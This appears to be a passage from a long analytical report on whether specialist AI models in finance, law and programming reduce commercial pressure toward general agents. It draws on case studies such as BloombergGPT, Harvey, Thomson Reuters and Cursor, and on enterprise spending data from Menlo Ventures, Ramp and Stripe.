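In 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, did roughly what Barnett considers wasteful. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that the company trained from scratch, with 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The researchers combined 363 billion tokens, or word fragments, of financial text such as news and company filings with 345 billion tokens of general text, because they wanted one model that excelled at finance and stayed competitive at everything else. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the training cost at $2.67 million.

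Early results favored the specialist. BloombergGPT beat three general-purpose models on four of five public financial tests. On questions about the tables in earnings reports, it scored 43%, against 36% for BLOOM, a model with more than three times as many parameters. Its lead was larger on Bloomberg's own sentiment analysis tests, which judge whether a text is good or bad news for a company. It averaged 62 on these, against 36 for the best of the others. But Wu and colleagues had chosen the other models largely because they had access to them, and stronger ones existed.

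Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT with OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special training in finance. The researchers, from Queen's University and J.P. Morgan, also included much smaller models that other teams had trained for one task each. The scores below are out of 100.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for that task |
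|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment toward a particular company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions about earnings reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT in four of the five comparisons. It trailed by four points in the other, but that test had only 98 samples, so the result is weak evidence either way. Bloomberg had kept its model private, so Li and colleagues had to use its published scores, and Bloomberg had drawn its own samples for the two sentiment tests. The most direct comparison is on questions about earnings reports, because both teams used the same public set. GPT-4 led by 33 points on those questions.

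The single-task models did surprisingly well. The best at finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical method far simpler than a language model. It scored 83 after training on similar financial documents but only 17 after training on general text, so it was of little use on text unlike its training data.

BloombergGPT therefore faced competition from GPT-4, which was better at tasks that needed reasoning, and from tiny models, which were better at some tasks that only needed consistent labeling. A model for a whole industry is broad enough to need expensive general training, but only that industry's customers pay for it. In Barnett's terms, Bloomberg had to bear its fixed cost alone, while OpenAI could spread a much larger one over customers in every industry.

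In April 2026 Wayne Barlow, Bloomberg's head of Terminal products, said in A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg’s ASKB Roadmap* that the model was a research project and that no Bloomberg product uses it. Instead, Bloomberg combines commercial models, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and smaller custom models, which it uses partly for speed. The DESK's *Bloomberg Terminal gains conversational AI interface* describes ASKB, the Terminal's new assistant, as a network of AI agents that runs on several commercial and open-weight models.

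Other financial firms seem to be making similar choices. A-Team Insight reports that they are building their own agents, increasingly on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google or open-weight models they host themselves. Third Bridge, which sells transcripts of interviews with industry experts, offers them through ChatGPT and Claude as well as ASKB. Bloomberg's remaining exclusive advantages are its data and its customers' habit of working on the Terminal.

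These customers are getting general-purpose models, but not much autonomy. ASKB can follow a schedule and work through several steps to prepare a report before a company announces its earnings, but the user then decides what to do. Barlow expects people to keep directing such systems. Errors are one obvious reason. In a poll of more than 100 senior decision-makers at UK financial firms, half named invented facts and wrong numbers as their main barrier to adopting AI.

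### Harvey's custom model and what replaced it

Law seemed to offer specialist models a better chance, because a lawyer needs to know thousands of cases and cite them exactly. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, first tried fine-tuning existing models and connecting them to a searchable library, but neither was good enough for case-law research. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, Harvey and OpenAI then built a custom model by adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data, starting with Delaware cases and expanding to the whole United States. Attorneys from ten of the largest law firms compared its answers with GPT-4's and preferred the custom model's 97% of the time, usually because they were longer and more complete.

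That lead was overwhelming, but it was over one general-purpose model at one moment. Gabe Pereyra, one of Harvey's founders, seems to have seen that general-purpose models could catch up. He advised other founders to take on harder versions of their problems, so that better models wouldn't solve them "as a side effect".

In May 2025 Harvey (2025) announced that it would use models from Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI's. Its stated reason was that general-purpose models had become much better at basic legal reasoning. In less than a year, seven of them had overtaken the system Harvey originally tested on BigLaw Bench, its own set of legal tasks. Harvey had built each model into its software and tuned the software for it, so the scores measured the product as well as the model. Even so, the improvement let Harvey adopt new models with far less effort and focus its own work on law firms'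 knowledge and procedures.

No single model was best at everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was excellent at drafting but struggled with trial preparation, because it reasoned badly about rules of evidence such as hearsay. Harvey began sending each task to whichever model suited it. In *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*, Grupen (2026) adds that using several suppliers makes the product more resilient.

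Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026) reports that general-purpose models improved from 60% on the benchmark in the days of GPT-4o to 90% with GPT-5 and its contemporaries. A specialist model that began that period 20 points ahead would have ended it behind unless its owner had kept retraining it.

### Contract review becomes work for agents

One of the main products in legal AI is the review table. Each row is a document, and each column is a question, such as whether a contract lets the supplier raise its prices. The AI fills in the cells, so reviewing 1,000 documents with 30 questions means filling in 30,000 cells.

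Harvey's *Rebuilding the Review Algorithm to Increase Accuracy and Speed* describes how the company redesigned these tables in early 2026 to show the AI's reasoning and cite a source for each sentence. Contract attorneys preferred the new version four times as often as the old one. A lawyer still had to set up and interpret the table, and Harvey presented review by agents as the next stage. By November, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, counted Harvey and its competitor Legora among the companies that had rebuilt contract review around agents in its report on business spending, *2026* (2026).

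Legora gives the example of due diligence, the checking of a company's contracts and liabilities before someone buys it. A lawyer gives the agent 100 documents. The agent makes a plan and sends sub-agents to work in parallel on employment, tax, real estate and five other areas of law, pausing when it needs a lawyer's judgment. Forty minutes later it delivers a draft report with the risks marked in red, amber or green. This is only a vendor's illustration, but it shows what Legora thinks lawyers will pay for.

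Legora's older product, the review table, has become a component of its agent, which can create one as one of its steps. This is one way narrow success can raise the value of agents. The table already did much of the reading, but people still had to divide up the documents, decide what to ask, and turn thousands of cells into a report. The agent adds the gain from joining these tasks (*J* in the earlier formula).

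In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested 28 models on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, whose tasks are complete pieces of legal work. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the requirements but met all of them in only 14.2% of the tasks. Thirteen models didn't fully complete a single task. A draft that meets nearly every requirement can still save a lawyer days, but someone has to find the requirements it missed.

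Like a robotaxi, a legal agent is autonomous without being general. A firm that buys one has not yet handed its payroll or marketing to an AI agent.

### Where a specialist still wins

In 2026, specialist models have their clearest advantage in filling those review tables. Harvey further trained GLM-5.2, a general-purpose open-weight model, on synthetic and public data for this one job. In Harvey's tests, the resulting model beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citation quality, at roughly a tenth of the cost per cell. Harvey still had to move this work from research into its product.

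The job suits a specialist model because it is the same every time. Every cell needs a short answer with a citation, in a fixed format, so the trainers could reward exactly the behavior they wanted. They also trained the model inside the working product, where it learned to leave a cell blank if the question didn't apply to the document. A general-purpose model has to get all of this from its instructions.

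High volume can make a specialist model worth training. Harvey's tables can hold up to 10,000 documents, so asking 30 questions of each one produces 300,000 cells. If a general-purpose model cost one cent per cell (an invented price), filling the table would cost $3,000, compared with $300 for the specialist. If the specialist cost $1 million to train, the savings would cover that after about 370 tables of that size. A company that serves hundreds of law firms could reach that number quickly, but a single small firm probably never would.

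Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, has made a similar choice with its first large language model, Thomson. It began using the model in August 2026 in Tabular Analysis, the review-table feature of its CoCounsel Legal assistant. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) reports that the company started there because high-volume review has a clear standard of accuracy, so any advantage should be apparent immediately.

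*Thomson* also provides real figures for Barnett's adaptation cost. Chen, Parker and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters. The final training run cost less than $450,000. The whole effort cost about $40 million, including staff and legal experts, and most of that went into research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. The estimated cost of training BloombergGPT is about six times that of Thomson's final run, for a model with an eighth of the parameters. Computing hardware improved between the two projects, so not all of the difference comes from adapting a model instead of training one from scratch.

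The $40 million may be the more useful number for a company thinking of copying Thomson Reuters, since the cheap final run depended on all the earlier experiments. But a second specialist model should cost much less than the first. Neither the $40 million nor the cost of the final run includes *F*, because someone else had already paid to train Qwen.

Thomson's gain in quality was small. It scored 79.7 on document processing, against 79.0 for the general-purpose Kimi K3 and 78.9 for Claude Opus 4.8. It averaged 78.4 across all the legal tests, and Opus averaged 78.3. It did worse at programming than the Qwen model it was based on. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* questions whether customers will find such a small improvement worth paying for. Low running costs are a better argument for Thomson, which LawNext describes as a fraction of the size and operating cost of competing models.

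Another test shows how better data can make a model look better than its competitors. Thomson Reuters connected its Thomson model to Westlaw and its other legal content, and gave the competing models a search engine for the open web. Thomson gave more complete and more factual answers. When the company gave four models the same access to its content, their scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91, and Thomson scored 0.89, so at least one general-purpose model did better.

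Specialists have less of an advantage on long, varied assignments. Harvey started from Kimi K3 and trained another model, Tenet, on about 1,750 legal assignments. Tenet completed nearly twice as many tasks on the Legal Agent Benchmark as Kimi K3. It ranked first on a version about contracts but second on the main benchmark. By November 19, a general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses the same kind of task. It completed 27.08% of the tasks at $10.55 each.

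A tenfold saving isn't worth much when a piece of work that might take a lawyer days costs about $10. The buyer cares far more about whether the work is right, and will switch to a better model even if it costs twice as much. A saving of $2,700 on every large review table matters more, which is probably why both companies' specialist models do best in the most repetitive part of the job.

### Specialist products and specialist models

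A specialist product does one kind of work for its buyer, while a specialist model is trained for that kind of work. Harvey's specialist product for lawyers ran on general-purpose models in 2025, and Legora sells a product that does too. Legaltech Hub's *Legora* describes the company's software as a layer that turns general-purpose language models into legal agents.

When a specialist product is built on general-purpose models, its success increases demand for those models. Suppose a legal AI company sells $100 million of subscriptions a year and spends $30 million on models from the frontier labs. A survey of software spending would count the full $100 million as spending on a narrow legal tool. If the company doubled its sales, however, the labs would collect another $30 million. The growth of legal AI is therefore not a sign that businesses prefer narrow AI.

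The company might later move 80% of this work to its own model, as Harvey is preparing to do with some of its work. The labs' income from the work would fall from $30 million to $6 million, and the lawyers might not notice any change. In this case narrow models take money away from the developers of general ones, which comes closer than anything else in finance and law to supporting the hope that narrow models reduce commercial pressure.

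But this support is odd, because Tenet, Thomson and the case-law model Harvey made with OpenAI all began as other companies' general-purpose models. Harvey (2026) calls Tenet its "first model", which seems to overlook the case-law model. The specialists' low costs depend on other companies training large general models and letting anyone download them. If those companies stopped, a new specialist would have to start from an aging model, pay a lab for the right to adapt a current one, or bear the fixed cost itself, as Bloomberg did.

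Even Thomson Reuters doesn't rely on its specialist model alone. SiliconANGLE's *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (2026) reports that CoCounsel uses the company's own model, Thomson, where it has an advantage and other companies' frontier models for the remaining tasks. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal* (2026) announced that American lawyers can also use CoCounsel from inside Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant. A lawyer describes a matter to Claude, CoCounsel plans and does the legal work, and the result comes back with citations. Improvements to CoCounsel therefore give that lawyer more reason to pay for Claude as well.

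## Programming tools: from code completion to general agents

Programmers started paying for AI before most lawyers did, and their first popular AI tool did much less than Harvey or CoCounsel. Their market therefore provides a longer record of what customers do after a limited tool succeeds.

### Code completion

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts programmers' code, launched its Copilot tool in 2021. According to GitHub's *Software is a team sport*, Copilot started with code completion, which works a little like predictive text on a phone. Microsoft says it suggests code as the developer types, from the rest of a line to a whole new block. A programmer who types the name of a function for converting miles to kilometers might see the rest of the function appear, and can accept it or keep typing. The programmer still decides what to build, which file to change and whether the result works.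 Copilot was then a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it left every action to a person.

Copilot sold very well, with 1.3 million paid subscribers in early 2024, according to CIO Dive. The Decoder reported that later that year Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Copilot was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it. The Decoder puts the purchase price at $7.5 billion. Copilot did more than code completion by then, but completion alone was still a large market. Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025) estimates that businesses spent $2.3 billion on it in 2025.

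Code completion earned this money while covering only a small part of a programmer's job. Suppose a programmer spends a quarter of the week typing new code and the rest reading old code, tracing faults, testing and talking to colleagues. By Amdahl's law, even a tool that eliminated the typing would make the programmer only a third faster, since 1/0.75 is about 1.33. In the earlier formula, *c* was low even though sales were high, so a product that could do the rest of the work still had a lot of residual value.

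### What a coding agent does

A coding agent starts from a request and works on the whole codebase. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the research team at Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, describes how this works. The agent receives a task and a codebase in an isolated environment. It chooses an action, such as searching for a phrase, opening a file or running a command, then reads the result and chooses the next action. It usually produces a set of changes to the files.

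One of the report's examples is a bug in a program that tried a scoring job up to three times. An engineer complained that the second and third attempts had succeeded but the program still ended with a failure message. The engineer named the suspect file, pointed to the logs and asked for a fix. The logs also contained unrelated warnings.

The cause was outside the logs and the file, in a tool called esbuild that translated the program into an older form of JavaScript before it ran. A bug in esbuild made the translated program keep the error from a failed attempt and raise it again after a later attempt had succeeded.

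Code completion couldn't have helped, because there was no unfinished line. An agent has to read the retry loop, compare it with the logs, ignore the irrelevant warnings and work out that the translated code differs from what the engineer wrote. One possible fix is to rewrite the line that triggers the esbuild bug. The agent can then write a test in which the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, run it, and hand over the change with an explanation.

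The engineer checks that one change at the end and makes none of the decisions in between. Demirer and colleagues describe this gain from joining tasks, which depends on the whole chain being reliable. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* reports that Devin, an early coding agent, solved 13.86% of the problems on the SWE-bench programming test in 2024, when the previous best was 1.96%. In 2025, agents routinely solved more than 80%. Some of that improvement may be memorization, since OpenAI stopped reporting its results on one version of the test after finding that leading models could reproduce the correct fixes from memory. Even so, programmers did change how they work. In *Meet the new Cursor*, Cursor's founders, Truell and Asif, write that within a year they went from editing files by hand to working with agents that write most of their code, but they admit that engineers are still "micromanaging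 individual agents".

### How spending changed

Menlo Ventures estimates that businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding products in 2026. Its growth figures imply the following totals for 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents sold by frontier labs | $1 billion | $24 billion | 24 times |
| Rest of the coding market | about $3.5 billion | $10 billion | 2.9 times |
| Total | about $4.4 billion | $34 billion | 7.7 times |

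The labs' products are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026), Menlo surveyed nearly 400 American executives who buy AI for their companies and combined their answers with its own market model. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe this market is huge and Anthropic leads it.

An outside estimate makes the scale believable. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites the data firm TickerTrends, which put Claude Code's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $15.1 billion on August 10. If Menlo's total is right, that leaves about $9 billion for Codex. This is a rough check, because Menlo counts only businesses and the two estimates may not cover the same customers. TickerTrends also found that growth had slowed to 5.2% over four weeks, after Claude Code's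 revenue had more than quintupled between February and June. At that rate, revenue would still nearly double in a year.

Rojas lists Cursor, Cognition and Factory among the leading companies in the $10 billion market outside the labs. They sell agents too, so this isn't a surviving market for simple completion. As in law, these companies may also pay the labs some of what they earn to use their models.

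### A specialist model from Cursor

Cursor is the best counterexample to the idea that general-purpose models win in programming. By February 2026 it had more than a million daily users and $2 billion in annualized revenue, according to *Cursor ships Composer 2*. It grew partly by offering other companies' models as soon as they came out, then began training its own. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* summarizes Cursor's reasoning that a model can store only so much in its weights, so one that uses all of that capacity for software engineering could be better and cheaper.

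Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, which keeps running costs down. Cursor first trained the model further on a large dataset of mostly code, then used reinforcement learning. The model tried each problem several times in a copy of Cursor's own working environment, and the training reinforced the better attempts. Cursor added rewards for good coding style and clear communication, and a penalty for using more time and text than a task needed.

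One of Cursor's founders told Bloomberg that the company had trained Composer 2 exclusively on code, according to The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*. This can only describe the training Cursor did itself, because Moonshot had already paid for the general training of the underlying model. The technical report describes even Cursor's own data as "code-dominated". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot says it is proud that its model provides "the foundation".

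Specialization raised the score on CursorBench, a test that Cursor builds from its engineers' real requests, from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. Composer 2 cost $2.50 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.4 cost at least $15 and Opus 4.6 cost $25.

CursorBench probably favors Composer, since Cursor writes the test and trains the model with the same tools. But an outside tester also found Composer's successor, Composer 2.5, to be good value. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and second on cost per task.

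### How general-purpose models caught up

Composer's price advantage lasted only a few months. The table below compares Cursor's July results on CursorBench with its November results on a harder version. Costs are per task. Luna (OpenAI) and Haiku (Anthropic) are small general-purpose models, each run at one of several effort settings.

| Model | July score | July cost | November score | November cost |
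|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | $0.44 | 27.7% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 56.8% | $0.82 | 29.4% | $0.25 |
| Haiku 5.5, low effort | not listed | not listed | 30.9% | $0.08 |
| Highest-scoring model | 70.5% | $17.32 | 57.8% | $13.43 |

In July, no cheaper model scored as high as Composer 2.5, but in November Haiku 5.5 scored slightly higher for about an eighth of the cost.

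Luna's score fell almost as much as Composer's on the harder problems, so the drop doesn't show a weakness particular to the specialist model. The general-purpose models gained mainly because their developers kept releasing new ones and cutting prices. A price cut took Luna's cost per task from almost twice Composer's to well under half of it. Cursor hadn't replaced Composer 2.5 in the meantime, so the comparison is partly between an old model and new ones. The next version of Cursor's table, from about the start of December, lists no Composer model.

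A small independent test also suggests that cheap general-purpose models can handle routine programming. Ruby on Rails (2026), which makes a popular tool for building websites, gave models 21 small tasks and three tries at each. GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, succeeded in 83% of its attempts, which cost about five cents each. It matched Grok 4.6, which Cursor helped to make, at a fifteenth of the cost.

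Newer general-purpose models could also overtake the labs' own coding variants. In the Composer 2 report, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 59.1 on CursorBench, almost five points below the general-purpose GPT-5.4. (OpenAI's own figures put the Codex model slightly ahead on Terminal-Bench, another programming test.) Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code scored 49.7% in July at $1.43 per task, while the general-purpose Kimi K3, at its lowest effort setting, scored 50.5% at $0.99.

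So specialization improved the base model a great deal, but the improvement equaled only a few months of general progress. Repeating the process on newer base models can keep a specialized model competitive, but it also makes the owner a regular user of new general-purpose models.

### Cursor's change of direction

According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the company trained Composer 2.5 "to be a coding specialist" but deliberately made its next model, Grok 4.5, broader. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, and added scientific problems, research papers and other office work to the training data. It was Cursor's first model for more than software engineering, and the company says it can handle finance, law "or anything else you do on a computer".

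SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August (Moon, 2026). Cursor (2026) says the deal gives it the computing power to build stronger models. It also says it has progressed from completing the next few lines of code to building AI "teammates" that customers can give real work to.

This case counts heavily against the hope that profitable narrow products reduce the pressure to build general agents. Cursor had a successful specialist product and a cheap specialist model, and it used its success to help build a general model. The training data for Grok 4.5 included trillions of tokens recorded from the use of Cursor. Cursor's new owner has its own ambitions for general AI and surely influenced the decision to help build a general model, so Cursor's customers may not have been the main reason for it. Cursor also still offers Composer 2.5 and plans more models of that size.

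### Whether completion prepared customers for agents

Programmers clearly wanted agents even when they had code completion, and both kinds of product gained customers at the same time. Menlo's earlier report puts business spending on all AI coding tools at $550 million in 2024 and $4.0 billion in 2025. Completion accounted for $2.3 billion of the 2025 figure, more than four times the 2024 total for all coding tools, while spending on agents and app builders grew from almost nothing.

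Completion may also have helped agents to sell, though this is harder to show. It got programmers used to accepting code they hadn't written, and it got companies used to paying for AI and setting rules for its use. Cursor could offer agents to people who already worked in its editor every day. Menlo describes how individual developers adopted Cursor first and then brought it into their companies.

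But Claude Code, the agent with the largest share of the market, didn't grow out of a completion product. Agents also became much more capable during the same period, which could explain most of their growth. Completion probably sped up the change for some companies, but agents would likely have succeeded without it.

Code completion covered only a small part of a programmer's work, so its history doesn't show how much commercial pressure to build general agents would remain if narrow models covered 95% of the job.

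### Whether a coding agent is a specialist

A coding agent also fits Drexler's picture of AI services quite well, because it finishes a bounded task and stops, and a person decides whether to use the result. On this reading, the $34 billion spent on coding products is no more evidence of demand for general agents than Waymo's sales are.

The comparison with Waymo has a weakness, though, because a coding agent's skills carry over to much of the work that people do on computers, while a robotaxi's do not. For example, a coding agent can find the differences between two lists of invoices by writing and running a short program. Composer 2, a coding specialist, has tools for reading files, running commands and searching the web. According to its technical report, developers increasingly give agents jobs such as monitoring experiments and analyzing data, so people have begun to use programming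 tools for a wider range of work.

A firm that uses a coding agent only to fix bugs is buying a narrow service. But the agent needs relatively few changes to do other office work, and its supplier can offer those changes to existing customers. Coding agents are therefore much easier to develop into general agents than robotaxis or tools that produce contract tables. The labs also use coding agents in their own research, so they have a reason to build them even without customers.

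### Work other than programming

Both leading labs have already extended their coding agents. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded from Claude Code into products such as Cowork, an agent for other office tasks, while OpenAI merged Codex into ChatGPT. These changes have made usage figures harder to interpret. OpenAI's head of Codex said in August that Codex had 20 million weekly users, but internal figures obtained by CNBC showed about the same number for OpenAI's coding and office agents combined, so some of those people may never have used the product to write software.

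Cursor's products have broadened in the same way. Its *Introducing Grok 4.7* advertises work on documents, spreadsheets and presentations alongside programming. Grok 4.7 completed 19.6% of tasks on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, compared with 6.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, although Fable did better on a test of clinical reasoning. Cursor chose which competitors to show, but its choice of tests suggests it now wants customers outside software departments.

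Those customers may be harder to win. DoNews points out that programmers already worked at computers on clear tasks, and could check an agent's work more easily than most people can because software comes with tests. Menlo similarly thinks that spending is concentrated where agents can verify their results. Contracts and marketing plans have no tests that can be run in seconds, so either more errors reach the customer or people have to do more of the checking, and both reduce the agent's value. The same products may therefore sell more slowly in other fields than the growth of coding agents suggests, even though developers have already made them general enough to try there.

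## Enterprise spending and Anthropic's share prospectus

Coding products account for only part of what businesses spend on generative AI. Menlo Ventures estimates that the total has grown about a hundredfold in three years.

| Year | Business spending on generative AI | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.7 billion | |
| 2024 | $8.5 billion | 5.0 times |
| 2025 | $33 billion | 3.9 times |
| By September 2026 | $177 billion | 5.4 times |

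The frontier labs' share of this money rose from 50% to 69% in the last year. The increase seems to weaken the case that specialized models will satisfy businesses, but that conclusion depends heavily on what Menlo counts.

### How Menlo makes its estimates

Menlo combines its survey with a market model that adds up spending on each kind of product. To estimate each AI model's market share, Menlo asks buyers how much of their AI work goes to each model, gives larger buyers more weight, and compares the result with published finances.

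This method leaves plenty of room for judgment. In its 2025 report, Menlo Ventures put spending at $11.5 billion for 2024 and $37 billion for 2025. Those figures are $3 billion and $4 billion higher than the ones in the new series, which covers only "deployment". The older report listed $4 billion of 2025 spending as infrastructure for training models, so Menlo has probably dropped that item.

The $177 billion also seems to be an annual rate rather than the amount businesses had spent by September. The labs' 69% share would be about $122 billion. But Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, according to the quarterly figures in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's was probably under $25 billion, judging by The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Multiplying the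 two companies' third-quarter revenue by four gives $108 billion, which is much closer to the $122 billion implied by Menlo's figures. If this reading is right, the last row of the table compares a full year's spending with the pace of a single recent month or quarter. That exaggerates the growth, though it was still very large.

Other analysts get very different totals. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares Menlo's $37 billion for 2025 with three other figures: $100–135 billion from adding up AI vendors' annualized revenue, $307 billion from the research firm IDC, and $1.478 trillion from its competitor Gartner. The largest is 40 times the smallest because each figure covers a different range of products and countries, so none of them is wrong.

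Menlo's series leaves out older, narrow machine learning, which is its main limit as evidence about commercial pressure. It doesn't count a bank's model for detecting card fraud or a supermarket's model for forecasting milk orders, because neither is generative AI. The advertising models that Meta and Google relied on long before 2023 are missing too. The series shows that businesses spend far more on general-purpose models than they did, but it can't show that narrow AI shrank or even grew more slowly than before.

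Menlo's 2025 report also left out AI features inside existing software and the fees that cloud companies charge for running models. A business pays those fees when it runs an open-weight model on rented machines. If Menlo made the same exclusions in 2026, its total misses some of the spending on the labs' cheapest competitors, and the labs' true share is below 69%.

Even the spending that Menlo does count understates how much businesses use those competitors. Open-weight models account for 19% of use but only 4% of spending, so a dollar spent on them buys more than five times as much use as a dollar spent on other models. A business that moved all its work from other models to open-weight ones could do the same amount of work while adding far less to the spending figures.

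Some specialized products have grown alongside the general ones. Spending on healthcare products, such as software that writes up doctors' consultations, rose from about $1.5 billion in Menlo's 2025 report to $3.7 billion in its 2026 report. Menlo also estimates that 55% of the added AI spending came from new budgets rather than existing software or labor budgets. So businesses seem to have bought general-purpose models mostly in addition to what they already had. They would have had little reason to find the extra money if they had been satisfied with their existing software.

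### What agents' share of tokens measures

Agents now produce 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Menlo reports that agents overtook human users there in February 2026 and that agent traffic has since grown 37-fold, while human traffic has grown fivefold. Menlo has invested in both OpenRouter and Anthropic, and acknowledges that OpenRouter is just one channel.

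Token counts are a poor measure of what buyers value, because agents use so many tokens. A person's question and its answer might take 2,000 tokens. An agent that fixes a bug might take 50 steps and reread 20,000 tokens of code and notes at each step, or a million tokens in total. With these invented numbers, agents would account for 80% of tokens even if people asked 125 questions for every bug they had an agent fix.

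Payment records suggest that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours, as Stevens (2026) concludes in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*. Ramp, which issues company cards and pays bills for businesses, compared its customers' AI use on different days of the week. Agents that ran without direction would also work on weekends, and if use were spread evenly across the week, Sunday would account for 14.3% of tokens. Sunday's share was 9.8% in late 2025 and fell to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions.

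The evidence that people start agents' work is stronger than the evidence that they supervise it. An engineer who gives an agent a task at two o'clock and comes back at four produces the same weekly pattern as one who watches every step. Sunday's share may also have fallen partly because the newer users keep ordinary office hours. Still, Ramp's data is evidence against the idea that businesses are already buying AI workers that run around the clock.

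The findings from OpenRouter and Ramp are compatible, because people can assign jobs during the working day to agents that use most of the tokens. This arrangement is closer to Drexler's bounded services than to a general agent that finds its own work, although the labs sell both to the same customers with the same models.

### A few firms make most of the payments

Ramp's data is also useful because it records actual payments and Ramp has less at stake than Menlo in a booming AI market, though it does have some interest, since it sells software for controlling AI costs. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Most of these firms are backed by venture capital and work in technology, finance or technical services.

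| Firms, by AI spending | Monthly spending per employee, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 |
| Top 10% | $801 |
| Top 1% | $10,200 |

At these rates, a firm with 50 employees would spend $816 a month on AI at the median and $510,000 a month in the top 1%.

Ramp's customers are probably keener on AI than most businesses, as 56.8% of them pay for it. The US Census Bureau surveys a much wider range of firms. In November 2026 it found that 49.6% of firms in the information sector, which includes software companies and publishers, used AI, compared with only 12.0% of specialty trade contractors, such as plumbers and roofers.

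This makes the claim that narrow models could meet "most business needs" ambiguous. If it means the needs of most businesses, it could be true and make little difference to the labs' revenue. Suppose a thousand firms pay the labs $100 million in total, and ten of them pay $80 million of that. If narrow models led the other 990 to cancel everything, the labs would lose $20 million. They would lose $40 million if only the ten big spenders switched, moving half their spending to narrow models.

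A roofing firm may also spend little on AI because most of its work takes place on roofs, where a language model is no help. In the earlier formula, *V*, the value of the work that AI could automate, is small for such a firm, so the residual value is small whether or not the firm has good narrow models. Or the firm may have paperwork worth automating and not have got around to it. Census figures on use can't separate these explanations, so low spending isn't a sign that narrow models have met the firm's needs.

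The pressure from current customers therefore comes mainly from a small group of technical firms, and from particular departments within them. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. The history of coding tools suggests that these teams already had narrow tools and still paid for something broader.

Demand outside engineering may be different. Customer service and support teams' share of classified spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian thinks this work is well suited to faster, cheaper models, and answering customers' questions is a fairly narrow job. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) had already named efficient models designed for specific business uses as a threat to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growth. If new customers mostly want such models, the labs will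 find it harder to earn back the cost of their most capable ones.

Spending hasn't yet shifted away from the most expensive models. These models, such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra, took 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September. Total AI spending on Ramp rose by only 1.65% that month, but the average price per token fell by 21%. If all the money had gone on tokens, token use would have risen by about 29%. Slow growth in spending isn't evidence that businesses have run out of work for general-purpose models, because use can grow quickly while prices fall.

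Payments to a wider group of AI companies are also still growing. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks nearly 20,000 businesses that take payments through Stripe and whose main product depends on AI, such as coding assistants and image generators. Their combined revenue rose 103% in the year to November 8, and the typical business's revenue rose 41%. Larger businesses are doing better, but smaller ones are still finding customers. Many of these businesses sell specialist products, though the index doesn't separate those that run on the labs' models from those that have their own.

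### Anthropic's revenue and its commitments

Current customer payments don't include most of what a lab expects to earn. Anthropic had to describe those expectations when it decided to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, and added its third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Shareholders can sue over a misleading prospectus, which makes it better evidence than a press release. The risk of lawsuits also encourages lawyers to list every conceivable danger, so a warning doesn't show that the company considers the danger likely.

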